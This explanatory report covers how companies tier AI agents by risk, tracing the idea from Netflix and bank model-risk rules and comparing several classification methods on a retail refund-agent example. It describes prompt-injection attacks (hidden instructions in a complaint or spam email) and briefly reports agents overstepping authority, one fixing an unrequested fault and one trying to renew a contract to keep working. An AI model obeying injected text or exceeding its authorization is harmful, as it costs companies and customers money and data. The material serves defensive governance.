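# Paved-road risk tiering: how companies match controls on AI agents to risk

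## What paved-road risk tiering is and where it came from

Paved-road risk tiering is a way for a company to govern the AI agents that its staff build and use. An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to choose and carry out steps towards a goal, with tools such as databases, email or code. An agent arranging a trip, for instance, might search for flights, check the traveller's calendar and buy the ticket. Agents that could do little harm may start without prior approval on a platform whose limits the company has set in advance. Agents that could do more harm must first meet stricter requirements for engineering, testing and human oversight.

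Paved-road risk tiering is a response to the problems companies have when every agent goes through the same review. Suppose a retailer wants an agent for customer refunds and is considering three versions. The drafting version reads the refund policy and the customer's order, then writes a reply that a clerk can send, change or discard. The clerk-approved version also prepares the refund and pays it once a clerk agrees. The autonomous version decides and pays by itself. If all three join the same queue for security, legal and privacy review, the drafting version may wait for weeks, although the worst it can do is give a clerk a bad reply. Reviewing it also leaves less time to examine the version that can pay out money on its own. Meanwhile, the clerks still have customers to answer, and some will paste complaints into a chatbot of their own choosing. This is shadow AI, meaning tools or agents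 that staff use without the company's knowledge or approval.

Consultants report much the same pattern. BCG's *AI Risk Management Needs a Better Model* describes companies where several departments review the same submission and often reach different conclusions, low-risk requests draw attention away from high-risk ones, and frustrated teams bypass the process. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, also warns of the opposite error, in which controls light enough for a simple agent leave an autonomous one with too few restrictions. It predicts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or shut down autonomous agents because of governance gaps they discover only after something goes wrong in live use. Shiva Varma, the analyst behind the prediction, told CIO Dive that many organisations have either no governance for agents or "a very blanket policy approach". Both firms sell advice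 on the problem, and the 40% figure is a forecast. Even without that figure, it is plausible that low-risk requests take attention from high-risk ones, because reviewers have limited time.

### The basic terms

A gate is a point where work stops until a person or committee approves it. A guardrail is a limit that the platform enforces automatically, such as the daily withdrawal limit on a cash machine.

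A paved road is a supported set of tools and defaults that makes the safe way to build something the easiest way. Many firms have something similar for business travel, a booking site with insurance and approved hotels already filled in. Most people use it because arranging the trip themselves would take longer.

A risk tier is a class of agents that are subject to the same controls because they could do similar harm. Driving licences are tiered in a similar way, with stricter requirements for lorries than for cars.

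Blast radius is the harm an agent could still do, despite the controls in place, if it made a mistake or someone manipulated it. A thief who steals a prepaid card with $50 on it can spend only $50, while one who steals a debit card and its PIN may empty the account. For the refund agent, the blast radius depends heavily on what the payment system will accept and which customer records the agent can open. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes, but a mistake could still lose just as much money.

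### Netflix's road

The road metaphor comes from software security at Netflix. Jason Chan, who led security there until 2021, recounts the change in thinking in *Security for High Velocity Engineering*. Chan had come from VMware, a software company that updated its online services once a month. Each release required 12 to 18 hours of downtime, 50 or 60 people in a room, and more than 100 pages of instructions. At Netflix in 2011, engineers were releasing code dozens of times a day. A security team that stopped each release for a design review or a test attack would have brought the company to a halt or, more likely, been overruled.

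Chan proposed the alternative of "guardrails, not gates" at the security conference LASCON in 2013. A gate stops a car while someone decides whether it may continue, whereas a guardrail keeps a moving car on the road. According to the security newsletter tl;dr sec, the phrase "paved road" was in public use by 2017, when Dianne Marsh spoke on the subject at the OSCON conference.

Two Netflix tools that Chan described in The Secure Developer's *Ep. #28, Developer Empathy with Jason Chan of Netflix* show how this worked in practice. Lemur issues the digital certificates that computers use to identify themselves and encrypt traffic. Certificates are awkward to request and configure, and a service can fail when one expires. Lemur made them simple to request, then monitored and renewed them automatically. Repokid managed permissions in Netflix's cloud systems. Each new application began with a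 base set of permissions, which the security team had derived from observing many earlier applications. Repokid then observed which permissions the application used and removed the rest after notifying its owners. Engineers did not have to understand cloud permissions, and an attacker who took over an application could do less with it.

Chan also gives an example of providing a supported tool before enforcing its use. Early on, many of the weaknesses at Netflix involved passwords and keys that engineers had left in their code. The security team held off on telling engineers to remove them because it had no supported place to store them, and each team would have invented a poor one. It first extended an existing tool to store these secrets, then persuaded teams to adopt it, and only after that began formal campaigns against secrets in code. By the same reasoning, a company should offer an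 approved way to build agents before it forbids unapproved ones.

Hasnain's *The Show Must Go On* quotes Netflix engineers as saying that a team with a typical application could go from an empty project to a production-ready service on the internet in a little under ten minutes. The engineers added that they had automated infrastructure setup and, because the risk was lower, streamlined the security review, which together saved developers days, if not weeks, on each application. This is the company's own estimate of speed, and it doesn't show whether applications on the paved road suffered fewer breaches than the rest.

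The meaning of "guardrail" has become stricter since then. One of Netflix's early tools, Security Monkey, only monitored the cloud environment and flagged likely problems for the security team. Chan reasoned that a team able to find and repair faults quickly can let people move quickly. The CNCF (2026), a foundation for open-source cloud software, now reserves "guardrail" for a hard stop, such as a rule that blocks public access to a storage area, and uses "safety net" for monitoring and recovery after the fact. (It calls a paved road a "golden path".) The stricter sense suits AI agents better because their mistakes can be harder to undo. Engineers may be able to close a badly configured storage area before anyone finds it, but a company can rarely recall an email, and recovering a refund from a stranger is nearly as hard.

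### Approval by class, in IT and in banks

The paved-road part of the idea came from Netflix. Sorting work by risk and approving a whole class at once is an older practice, which IT departments have used for years to decide who may alter a running system. Under ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services, a "standard change" is low-risk, well understood and fully documented, and BMC explains that staff can carry it out without further authorisation. Atlassian gives the examples of adding memory and replacing a failed router with an identical one. Once someone has assessed the risk of that procedure, repeating the assessment for every router would add nothing.

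Universities publish their versions of these rules. Under Ohio State University's *Change Request Process Flow*, a change advisory board designates a type of change as standard in advance, and only if staff can repeat the process successfully. Under Metro State's *Change Enablement* policy, the depth of assessment for nonstandard changes should be proportional to the risk.

This comparison is imperfect in one important way, because replacing a router with an identical one is the same job every time, while agents' work varies. Two agents built on the same platform may do quite different jobs, and a single agent may handle the same request differently from one day to the next. So a company cannot pre-approve what an agent will do the way it pre-approves a router swap, but it can pre-approve the limits around the agent, which stay the same from one agent to the next.

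The tiers themselves have a precedent in banking, where a "model" usually means a quantitative method, such as a formula that estimates how likely a borrower is to default. The US Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) told banks to manage models more rigorously where a failure would do the bank particular harm, a consideration it called materiality. It also asked for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective and informed people who can get a model changed. Effective challenge depends on those people's incentives, competence and influence, and the same criteria could apply to a committee that reviews AI agents.

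British regulators went further and asked for explicit tiers. Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), in force since May 2024, banks rate each model for materiality and complexity. Materiality depends on the model's size (for instance, how many customers it affects), its purpose, and its weight in business decisions. Complexity depends on factors such as the quality of the data and how hard the model is to explain. The resulting tier determines how rigorously and how often the bank must test the model. People independent of the model's developers recheck the tier, so a team cannot put its own model in a lower tier without review.

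The newest American version comes closest to having a low-risk tier. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (April 2026), which replaced the 2011 text, defines materiality as a combination of exposure and purpose. For a model that a bank judges immaterial, risk management may consist of identifying the model, monitoring its performance and watching for conditions that would make it material. Paved-road schemes treat harmless agents in nearly the same way, listing and monitoring them but otherwise letting them run.

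None of this binds banks in their use of AI agents. The 2026 guidance sets no enforceable standards, and a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The US agencies plan to request information on both, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). Companies that tier their agents are borrowing a design regulators wrote for statistical models, and they have to work out for themselves how much of it applies to agents.

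### An optional road and a compulsory boundary

The two ideas conflict because paved roads are optional and risk tiers are mandatory. For Chan, a paved road consists of "well-supported, optional solutions for common problems", and compulsory ones would be called requirements. Netflix engineers could choose not to use Lemur, but they then had to find a certificate authority themselves and make sure that no certificates expired. The security team made the road so convenient that few would bother to leave it. With risk tiers, the team behind the autonomous refund agent cannot move it into the same tier as the drafting tools because the review is tedious.

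A company can keep most of its teams' freedom and most of its control over risk by letting teams choose their tools but not their exposure to risk. Teams can still build an agent off the paved road, but it needs approval before it starts. Agents built on the road can start without approval, within fixed limits. Something of this idea was already present at Netflix. Chan compared the company's self-service tools to a supermarket's self-checkout, where most shoppers can serve themselves but anyone buying alcohol or cigarettes needs a member of staff. The security team had to find the smallest set of things that needed similar treatment.

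Netflix's culture of "freedom and responsibility" resembles legal liability, in that people choose freely and answer for the outcome afterwards. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four considerations for choosing between liability and rules set beforehand: who knows more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for the harm in full, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Shavell was writing about society, but the considerations apply fairly well to a company. An engineer whose certificate expires can fix the problem by working late, but a marketing team whose agent has emailed the customer database to a stranger cannot make up for the loss, whatever responsibility it accepted in advance. It is less clear who knows more about the risk, because the team knows its own agent better than any committee does, while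 the committee has probably seen more ways for agents to fail. Leaving people alone is cheaper to run. Together, these considerations suggest making controls compulsory where the possible loss is large and leaving teams free to choose where it is small.

The paved road can also fail if a company sets the risk boundary too low. Almost all useful work then needs approval, and the unapproved chatbot becomes the convenient option again.

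### When a review is worth its cost

A short formula shows why the size of the possible loss should decide who waits. Let p be the chance that an agent has a serious defect, d the share of such defects that a review catches, and L the loss if a defect gets through. Let R be the cost of the review and D the cost of the delay it causes. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. A review reduces it to p × (1 − d) × L, so the saving is p × d × L, and prior review pays when

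p × d × L > R + D

As an illustration, suppose that 2% of agents have a serious defect, that review catches half of them, and that review and the delay it causes cost $1,500 per agent. Review then saves, on average, 1% of the loss a defect would cause, so it breaks even when that loss is $150,000.

| Possible loss (L) | Expected saving from review | Cost of review and delay | Net result of reviewing | Defect rate above which review pays |
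|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $50 | $1,500 | −$1,450 | 60% |
| $150,000 | $1,500 | $1,500 | $0 | 2% |
| $2,000,000 | $20,000 | $1,500 | +$18,500 | 0.15% |

The drafting version of the refund agent might belong in the top row, since it can't pay or send anything and the likely damage is a few mistaken promises that a clerk missed. The company should skip the review for this version. The autonomous version might belong in the bottom row because it has a direct link to the payment system, and a review would cost little compared with the damage it could prevent.

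The last column matters most in practice because nobody knows p for an agent that does not yet exist. If the possible loss is $5,000, skipping the review would still be correct even if the company's estimate of the defect rate were off by a factor of 20. If the possible loss is $2 million, a defect rate of one in 500 is enough to justify the review.

A paved road reduces L by limiting the damage an unreliable agent can do, though good defaults may also make agents more reliable. *How Large Companies Can Move Fast in AI* recommends a similar approach for experiments in general, using a sandbox that strictly limits the downside so that teams can work without asking permission. That sandbox may be just a written policy, such as testing only on employees, with no sensitive data and a fixed computing budget. For AI agents, "sandbox" usually means something stricter, an isolated environment from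 which an agent cannot reach live systems or the credentials for them. If the retailer's developers build the autonomous version in such an environment, with invented customers and a dummy payment system, the possible loss drops from the bottom row of the table to the top. They can start right away and won't need a review until they want to connect real payments.

However, the cap has to cover every way the agent could cause harm. A $5,000 ceiling on refunds doesn't limit the loss if the agent can also read the whole customer database and send email. L for that agent is what a leak of the database would cost.

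Factory managers faced a version of this problem long ago when deciding which delivered parts to inspect. W. Edwards Deming, the American authority on quality control, compared the share of defective parts in a delivery with the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of letting a bad one through. If the share is above that ratio, the factory should inspect everything, and if it is below, nothing. Baudin (2017) compares this rule with the common practice of accepting trusted suppliers' parts unchecked and inspecting all parts from new ones. Deming's rule is the review formula with perfect inspection and no cost of delay. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) notes that the all-or-none result holds only under certain assumptions, and agents vary far more than machine parts do. The rule still gives a reason to distrust the quick look at everything that many committees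 settle for, because a quick look has a low d and still delays harmless agents.

The formula has weaknesses. It treats d as given, but a review can easily become a form that nobody reads closely. Research on change approval in software is directly relevant to how much such reviews catch. The formula also compares a rare catastrophe with a frequent nuisance by their average losses, but a company that could not survive the catastrophe should give it more weight. Finally, L should include harm to customers, which a company may leave out of its own calculations.

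It also treats agents one at a time. The Federal Reserve asks banks to assess model risk both individually and in aggregate, because models that share data or assumptions can fail together, and agents on a paved road share a lot by design. If 1,000 agents each have a possible loss of $5,000 and one fault in the platform removes the cap from all of them, the company stands to lose at least $5 million. On the same illustrative percentages, reviewing the platform would save an expected $50,000, so the platform needs a thorough review even though the individual agents don't.

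## Deciding which tier an agent belongs in

A company has to assign an agent to a tier before the agent has done any work, so the company relies on a description of what the agent will read, what it will be able to do and who will oversee it. AI companies and advisers have published several methods for choosing a tier from this description, but the methods often place the same agent in different tiers. These differences matter because a team can start right away under some tiers but has to wait for a review under others.

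The retailer's refund agent can serve as a test case. Version A drafts replies, and a clerk checks each one. The retailer has split the autonomous version into B and C. Version B sends replies itself and pays refunds of up to $50, but passes larger ones to a clerk. Version C refunds any amount without consulting anyone and can edit customer accounts, for instance by changing the email address. The retailer keeps the clerk-approved version as a fallback in case B or C proves too risky.

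### Scoring twelve properties

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, present a scored questionnaire for companies that build their own agents. All three work at the Responsible AI Institute, which offers ARC as an online tool. (Khoo, Foo and Lee use the same initials for a different framework, Agentic Risk & Capability, developed partly at GovTech Singapore.)

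A team using ARC first picks one of five autonomy levels, a scale that Liu and colleagues take from work by Feng and colleagues. At level 1 the person directs every action, and at level 2 the person and the agent plan and act together. At level 3 the agent leads but consults the person for expertise and preferences. At level 4 the agent stops only to get approval in specified risky situations, and at level 5 the person can only watch.

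The team then scores the agent 1, 2 or 3 on each of twelve dimensions. The table summarizes what each score means and gives example scores for the three refund versions.

| Dimension | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | The agent acts, but a person can intervene | No real-time oversight | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Decision scope | One task | A whole function | The whole enterprise | 1 | 1 | 2 |
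| Temporal coupling (errors compounding over time) | Isolated actions | Chained steps | Continuous feedback loops | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Action authority | Read-only or advisory | Creates or changes content | Full authority to execute transactions | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| System reach | One internal system | Several internal systems | Third-party or cross-domain systems | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Blast radius | One user or a small group | A team or department | The whole enterprise, or public-facing | 1 | 3 | 3 |
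| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Partly reversible | Irreversible or cascading | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Control authority | Works alone | Supervises other agents | Directs fleets of agents | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Public or non-sensitive | Internal or confidential | Regulated or "crown-jewel" | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Aggregation risk (harm from combining data) | None | Limited | Across sessions, or by inference | 1 | 1 | 2 |
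| Data egress paths (ways for data to leave) | Constrained | Several, all controlled | External or through many tools | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Average** | | | | 1.25 | 2.00 | 2.42 |
| **Tier** | | | | 2 | 3 | 3 |

An agent belongs in Tier 1, the lowest, if it scores 1 on every dimension and its average is below 1.5. It belongs in Tier 2 if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5. A score of 3 on any dimension puts it in Tier 3, as does autonomy level 5. Autonomy level 3 or 4 moves a borderline agent from Tier 1 to Tier 2. A system made of several agents takes the highest tier of any agent in it.

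The average never changes the tier. It can reach 1.5 only if at least one score is above 1, and any score above 1 already rules out Tier 1. The tier therefore depends only on the highest score and the autonomy level.

This rule is needed because an average can hide a severe risk. Liu and colleagues give the example of a decision-support system, which advises a person who then makes the decision. Its average score is only 1.42, which would suggest low risk, but it may work with regulated medical or financial data. It therefore scores 3 for data sensitivity and goes into Tier 3.

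The tier determines the controls. Tier 1 agents need documentation, audit logs and basic human oversight. Tier 2 agents typically have limits on the model's behaviour, a kill switch and closer monitoring. Tier 3 agents can require outside validation, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators and perhaps board approval before launch.

One score can change the refund agent's tier. Version A gets a 2 for data sensitivity if the retailer regards an order as confidential. But an order contains a name and address, which privacy law covers in many countries, so a cautious assessor could call it regulated data and score it 3. That change would move Version A, a drafting assistant, from Tier 2 to Tier 3. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective and that different users may reach different results.

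### An empty bottom tier

Liu and colleagues apply ARC to an illustrative example of each of seven agent types. They place four in Tier 3, three in Tier 2 and none in Tier 1.

| Illustrative agent | Autonomy level | Dimensions with a score of 3 | Average | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agent | 5 | Autonomy, temporal coupling, persistence, data sensitivity | 2.33 | 3 |
| Tool-using agent | 3 | System reach, data egress paths | 2.08 | 3 |
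| Physical agent, such as a self-driving car | 5 | Autonomy, action authority, blast radius, reversibility | 1.92 | 3 |
| Decision-support system | 1–2 | Data sensitivity | 1.42 | 3 |
| Transaction agent | 3 | None | 1.25 | 2 |
| Knowledge assistant | 1–2 | None | 1.17 | 2 |
| Code autocomplete | 1 | None | 1.17 | 2 |

Code autocomplete suggests the next lines of a program and cannot run code or change a file. Liu and colleagues list Tier 1 as the expected result for such a tool, yet it scores Tier 2. It gets a 2 for keeping context during a session and another 2 because it might see confidential source code. Most useful office assistants would also keep context and handle confidential information. If a company adopted ARC unchanged and let only Tier 1 agents start without approval, hardly anyone could use its paved road.

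Letting Tier 2 agents start freely too could fix this, but it would also let the transaction agent start freely, because that agent is in Tier 2. Liu and colleagues describe agents of this type as executing purchases, payments and claims, yet they give their example a 1 for action authority, the score for an agent that only reads or advises. A 3 fits the rubric's wording better and would put the agent in Tier 3. Saxena's *Agentic AI Governance Lessons from Financial Services* describes payment agents that began as advisers at banks and payment networks. The companies relaxed confirmation requirements and connected new systems, one reasonable step at a time, until the agents had the action authority of a high-risk deployment. A score of 1 seems too low for such agents. The scores are only illustrative, but a product team in a hurry could underrate a payment agent, as ARC's designers appear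 to have done.

A highest-score rule also becomes stricter with every dimension added. If each of the twelve dimensions independently had a 10% chance of scoring 3, an agent would have a 0.9¹², or about 28%, chance of avoiding a 3 on all of them, so about 72% of agents would be placed in the top tier. Similarly, if each dimension independently had a 90% chance of scoring 1, only about 28% of agents would qualify for Tier 1.

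Real scores are correlated, because an agent that works without supervision is also likely to have wide access. The 3s then cluster on fewer agents, so the top tier is smaller than 72%. The seven examples show some clustering. Of their 84 scores, 11 (about 13%) are 3s. If scores were independent, that rate would put 81% of agents in Tier 3, but only four of the seven (57%) are there. Seven made-up profiles are weak evidence about a real company's agents, though having more than half in the top tier would still mean a lot of reviewing.

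For comparison, US federal agencies rate the possible harm to an ordinary computer system's confidentiality, integrity and availability as low, moderate or high, and the most severe rating applies to the whole system. According to Nextgov's *High-impact federal systems are vulnerable and under constant assault* (2016), 24 agencies had 912 high-impact systems, almost 10% of their total. One reason for the small share is that agencies rate three things instead of twelve. If the three ratings were independent, each would be high about 3.5% of the time. Twelve such ratings would put 34% of systems in the top tier.

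The other reason is a stricter definition of "high". GAO's *Agencies Need to Improve Controls over Selected High-Impact Systems* (2016), the audit behind the figure, defines high-impact systems as those holding information whose loss could cause catastrophic harm. Under ARC, an agent can score 3 simply because it deals with the public. A company could keep the highest-score rule and reserve 3s for harm it would struggle to absorb.

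The retailer could also keep the scores separate when choosing controls. US national security agencies rate the same three kinds of harm but do not combine the ratings into one level. CNSS's *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022) explains that separate ratings allow more specific controls and leave less to adjust afterwards. If version A scored 3 only for data sensitivity, the retailer could restrict its access to customer records and skip the payment tests, since version A cannot pay anyone. ARC partly does this, because a team also ticks risk factors, such as financial transactions or credit decisions, that affect the recommended controls but not the tier.

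Liu and colleagues anticipate the complaint that their rule is too restrictive. They mention ambient voice technology, which Britain's National Health Service introduced despite its high-risk features, and credit it with large gains in clinical efficiency. They reply that no number of low-risk properties should offset one high-risk property. They add that an early warning gives developers time to build guardrails, and that tools built without regard to governance will not survive once the rules become binding.

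The reply is convincing for agents with a truly dangerous property, but less so for the agents the complaint is about, which score a 3 too easily. Liu and colleagues do not weigh the burden of sending those agents to a full review.

### Four questions and a matrix

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses a much shorter screen for its own agents. Clinton (2026), in *Zero risk isn't the job*, lists four questions that the company's security reviewers ask:

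- What untrusted content does the agent read?
- What can it do, and on whose behalf?
- What is its blast radius, in scope and severity?
- Can the company see what it does, and tell its actions from a person's?

Untrusted content is anything an attacker could plausibly write or alter, such as outside email or a public web page. It exposes an agent to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. For example, a customer's complaint might include an instruction to approve the refund, written in white text on a white background. If an agent reads no untrusted content, Clinton puts the agent-specific risk "near zero" and advises companies to move quickly.

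"Near zero" understates the risk when the agent's own errors are included. An agent can misread a genuine price list, and Anthropic's incident-response agent, which read no untrusted content, once set out to fix a fault that nobody had asked it to fix. The first question is a good test of exposure to attackers, but the question about blast radius has to cover the agent's own errors.

| Question | Version A | Version B | Version C |
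|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | Customers' messages | Customers' messages | Customers' messages |
| Possible actions | Writes a draft for a clerk | Sends replies and pays up to $50 | Pays any amount and edits accounts |
| Blast radius | A bad draft that a clerk misses | Bad replies and many small wrongful refunds | Large losses and stolen accounts |
| Visibility | The helpdesk software keeps every draft | Depends on whether payment logs separate agents from clerks | Same as B, with account changes to log as well |
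| Likely decision | Start | Start with a small group, once a limit on total refunds is in place | Redesign before approval |

The four questions have no scoring rule, so the decisions in the last row are judgements. Version A is easy to judge because Clinton recommends nearly the same design. For a personal agent that handles email and also reads web search results, Clinton suggests a default of letting it write drafts but never send them outside the company without human review. Version B fits Anthropic's usual practice of enabling an agent for a few people, watching its activity and then expanding access.

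The four questions and ARC give different results for version A because they weigh different factors. Under ARC, version A leaves Tier 1 because it remembers a session, connects to several internal systems and reads internal data. The four questions focus on what could happen as a result, which is not much because a clerk reads every draft.

They also disagree about version B, which ARC puts in the same tier as version C. Lowering version B's $50 payment limit, even to $1, would not move it out of Tier 3. An assessor might decide that capped payments fall short of "full" transaction authority and give it a 2 there, but it would still score 3 for dealing with the public and 3 for sending data outside. The difference between B and C is probably the most important fact about them for the retailer's finance department.

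ARC can identify some risks that a short screen can miss, such as those created by an agent's memory. If a refund agent remembers earlier cases, an instruction hidden in one customer's message might still influence it when it handles the next customer. ARC also provides a written record of why an agent is in its tier, which Saxena recommends showing to a regulator, auditor or board. By contrast, Clinton wants the four questions to reveal the conditions under which a company would approve an agent, and two reviewers could give the same four answers and still disagree about the tier.

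A matrix is a compromise, with set categories but no numbers. Kaganovich and Chuvakin (2026), in *Risk Tiering AI Use Case*, advise Google Cloud's customers to work through five steps:

1. Decide how much the system can do without a person. Executing transactions alone is critical, acting only after a person approves is moderate, and drafting or summarising internal text is low.
2. Decide whether it is a tool that stays within fixed bounds, an agent that chooses its own steps, or a collection of agents that interact.
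3. Check which data it can reach, how much and for how long.
4. Ask who suffers if it fails. Customer-facing systems usually carry more risk than employee-facing ones, and back-office systems carry the least.
5. Identify the controls that would reduce the harm, and verify that they work everywhere the system operates.

The matrix's first step rates versions B and C as critical, so the $50 limit makes no difference there either. Kaganovich and Chuvakin warn that their categories of who is harmed are illustrative, and that a back-office process can be high-risk in some businesses. They give no formula for combining the five steps, so a company would have to write its own and choose, as ARC's designers had to, between averaging the results and using the worst one.

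Two of their warnings are useful with any method. A control should count only if the company can verify it programmatically, so a written policy telling an agent not to open certain files should not lower its tier. And if the person who approves an agent's work lacks the competence or time to assess it, the system is effectively autonomous. A clerk who had to clear 400 of version A's drafts in an eight-hour shift, for example, would have 72 seconds for each, including the time to read the customer's complaint. If the clerk starts sending drafts unread, the retailer should classify version A as an agent that sends replies itself.

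### Dangerous combinations

Some risks arise only when an agent has several properties at once. Reading private records does little damage if the agent has no way to send them anywhere, and an agent that can send email cannot leak records it has never seen. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs
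- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate externally

If a task needs all three, the agent should not work autonomously. It needs supervision, through a person's approval or some other reliable check.

Meta explains the rule with an email assistant. An attacker sends spam with hidden instructions to forward the private contents of the inbox. The attack succeeds only if the assistant reads the spam, can open the inbox and can send mail. It would fail if the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, worked in a test environment without real data, or needed its owner's approval to send each message. An agent can also change properties partway through a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

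Version A reads customers' messages and private orders but cannot act on them, so it has two of the three properties and passes. Versions B and C have all three and fail. The Rule of Two gives the same result as the four questions for version A and the same result as ARC for version B, and the $50 limit again makes no difference. To comply, the retailer could use the version that requires a clerk's approval.

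Meta chose a rule about an agent's design because filters that try to detect prompt injection have a poor record. A limit on what an agent can do still holds when a filter fails. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 study by 14 researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one (Willison, 2025, *New prompt injection papers*). For most of the defences, more than 90% of the attacks succeeded, although the success rates originally reported were mostly near zero. Models have improved since, and Clinton reports that attack success rates keep falling but have not reached zero.

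Willison, a software developer whose earlier "lethal trifecta" helped inspire the rule, likes it but objected to Meta's diagram, which marked the pairing of untrustworthy inputs with the power to change things as "safe". An agent with those two properties can do harm without seeing any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" was meant to cover any system that matters, so an agent without that property could act only somewhere like a sandbox. Meta then changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk". Under Ayzenberg's reading, the retailer could not bring version B down to two properties by hiding customers' names, because the payment system is itself sensitive.

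The Rule of Two addresses only prompt injection. Meta lists an agent's own mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems the rule does not solve. Suppose another agent reads only the warehouse's record of returned goods, which no outsider can alter, and pays the matching refunds. It passes because it has only two of the rule's three properties, but it could still send 10,000 wrong payments if it misread a column. A company that used the Rule of Two alone would let that agent start without a review.

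### The worst an agent can finish

Deciding an agent's tier also requires estimating the size of the possible loss. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) calls this the agent's "maximum completed effect", meaning the most consequential outcome it can produce before another independent decision is required. OpenAI distinguishes this from the agent's blast radius and from its reachable surface, which is all the data, actions and destinations it can reach.

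Distinguishing an agent's reachable surface from its maximum completed effect helps in Version C, where a clerk would have to approve every refund above $50 and every account change. The agent could still prepare a $4,000 refund but could not complete one, so its maximum completed effect would be much smaller than before, even though its reachable surface would be almost the same.

Version B could lose far more than the $50 at stake in a single refund. Nobody makes a decision between refunds, so a fraudster who finds wording that works can use it again, and a thousand such messages would cost $50,000. The retailer also needs a limit on the total, such as $5,000 a day, and a clerk who checks the day's refunds before the limit resets. The possible loss from payments is then $5,000, which is too little to justify a prior review on the illustrative figures used earlier.

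An agent's tier depends on more than payments. OpenAI discusses an agent much like version A, which summarises customer cases and drafts responses. Requiring a person's approval can stop a bad message from going out, but it cannot undo the agent's reading of a sensitive record or prevent a leak by another route. Version A should therefore be able to open only the order it is handling. Version B needs the same restriction and should be able to reply only to the address on that order.

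Some effects are hard to express in money. In another of OpenAI's examples, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The supplier and the amount may both be within its limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody authorized the agent to do. An assessor who looked only at spending limits would miss this, so the assessor should also ask what commitments the agent could make in the company's name.

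A limit can lower an agent's tier only if the agent cannot get around it. OpenAI advises placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, so that the payment action itself enforces the payment threshold. If version B's $50 limit is only a sentence in its instructions, an attacker may be able to get the agent to ignore it, so the retailer should classify version B as if it had no limit.

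### Scoring actions instead of agents

All the methods so far classify each agent as a whole, so a single dangerous ability can delay a lot of harmless work. Version C mostly handles small refunds, but it would wait for the strictest review because it can also change an email address.

Meta (2026) avoids this in its own infrastructure by scoring actions separately from the assets they affect, such as databases. In its example, deleting a table of employees' personnel data is high-risk, but deleting a table of synthetic test data is not, because anyone can recreate it. Meta uses AI models to score the risk of each action and the importance of each asset. Guardrails then allow or block each request based on who is making it, what they want to do and what it would affect. A few actions are off limits to agents on any asset, including creating new identities and raising their own security privileges.

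For version C, the scores might look like this:

| Action | What it affects | Risk | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a reply | A draft folder | Low | Allow |
| Refund $30 | A recent order | Low, within a daily total | Allow |
| Refund $4,000 | A recent order | High | Ask a clerk |
| Correct a delivery address | An order not yet shipped | Medium | Ask a clerk |
| Change an email address | A customer's account | High, since it could hand the account to a thief | Block |

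With these rules, version C becomes version B with a few extra abilities that need a clerk's approval, so the retailer gets most of the benefit and avoids the worst of the risk.

Meta also measures how often guardrails interrupt work, by tracking the share of sessions, requests and users that run into one each day. If the figures get too high, engineers replace broad guardrails with narrower ones. Meta does not publish the figures, so it is unclear how much the approach reduces interruptions.

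It also requires a company to give every agent its own identity and to score every action and asset the agents can reach, which at Meta means thousands of services and millions of data stores. A misconfigured agent that does not use its assigned identity can bypass the guardrails. A smaller company could start with the few systems where mistakes would do the most harm, such as payments, customer records and outgoing email.

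Scoring actions one at a time can miss risks that come from combining them. Reading a customer's record and sending an email may each be acceptable, but an agent that does both can leak the record. For this reason, OpenAI advises companies to review each capability alone and in combination. Action scores also don't settle who may start building an agent. A new agent might use dozens of actions, and the company still has to decide whether anyone should review it first.

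### Choosing a method

None of these publications reports how often agents in each tier caused harm, so the choice between the methods has to rest on reasoning about what the tier is for. Maximum completed effect is the best starting point for deciding whether a team must wait, because it comes closest to the possible loss, which determines whether a review is worth the time. The Rule of Two is a quick second check for agents that attackers can influence. ARC's twelve dimensions are more useful as a checklist for agents that already need a review, where the extra detail is worth the time and giving a few too many 3s does less harm.

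In this sequence, version A can start immediately, provided it can open only the order it is handling and the clerks actually read its drafts. Version C belongs in the top tier until the retailer separates version C's dangerous actions from the rest.

Version B is harder to place. Its losses are capped, but it has all three properties in Meta's rule, and a spending limit is not the supervision the rule requires. The retailer could insist on the clerk-approved version, or accept losing up to $5,000 on a bad day in exchange for faster service. If it accepts that risk, a middle tier with a short review seems right, since someone should test the limits before customers do. The review should also check for legal duties, which apply regardless of tier.

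A company can test its chosen method before relying on it by having several assessors separately assign tiers to the same set of agent descriptions, for example 20, and comparing the results. If the assessors often disagree, the definitions need more examples. If nearly every agent lands in the top tier, including ones that everyone considers harmless, the threshold is too low. The descriptions should include a few agents that have already caused trouble, to check that the method doesn't put them in the lowest tier.

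## Building the low-risk tier so that experiments can start at once

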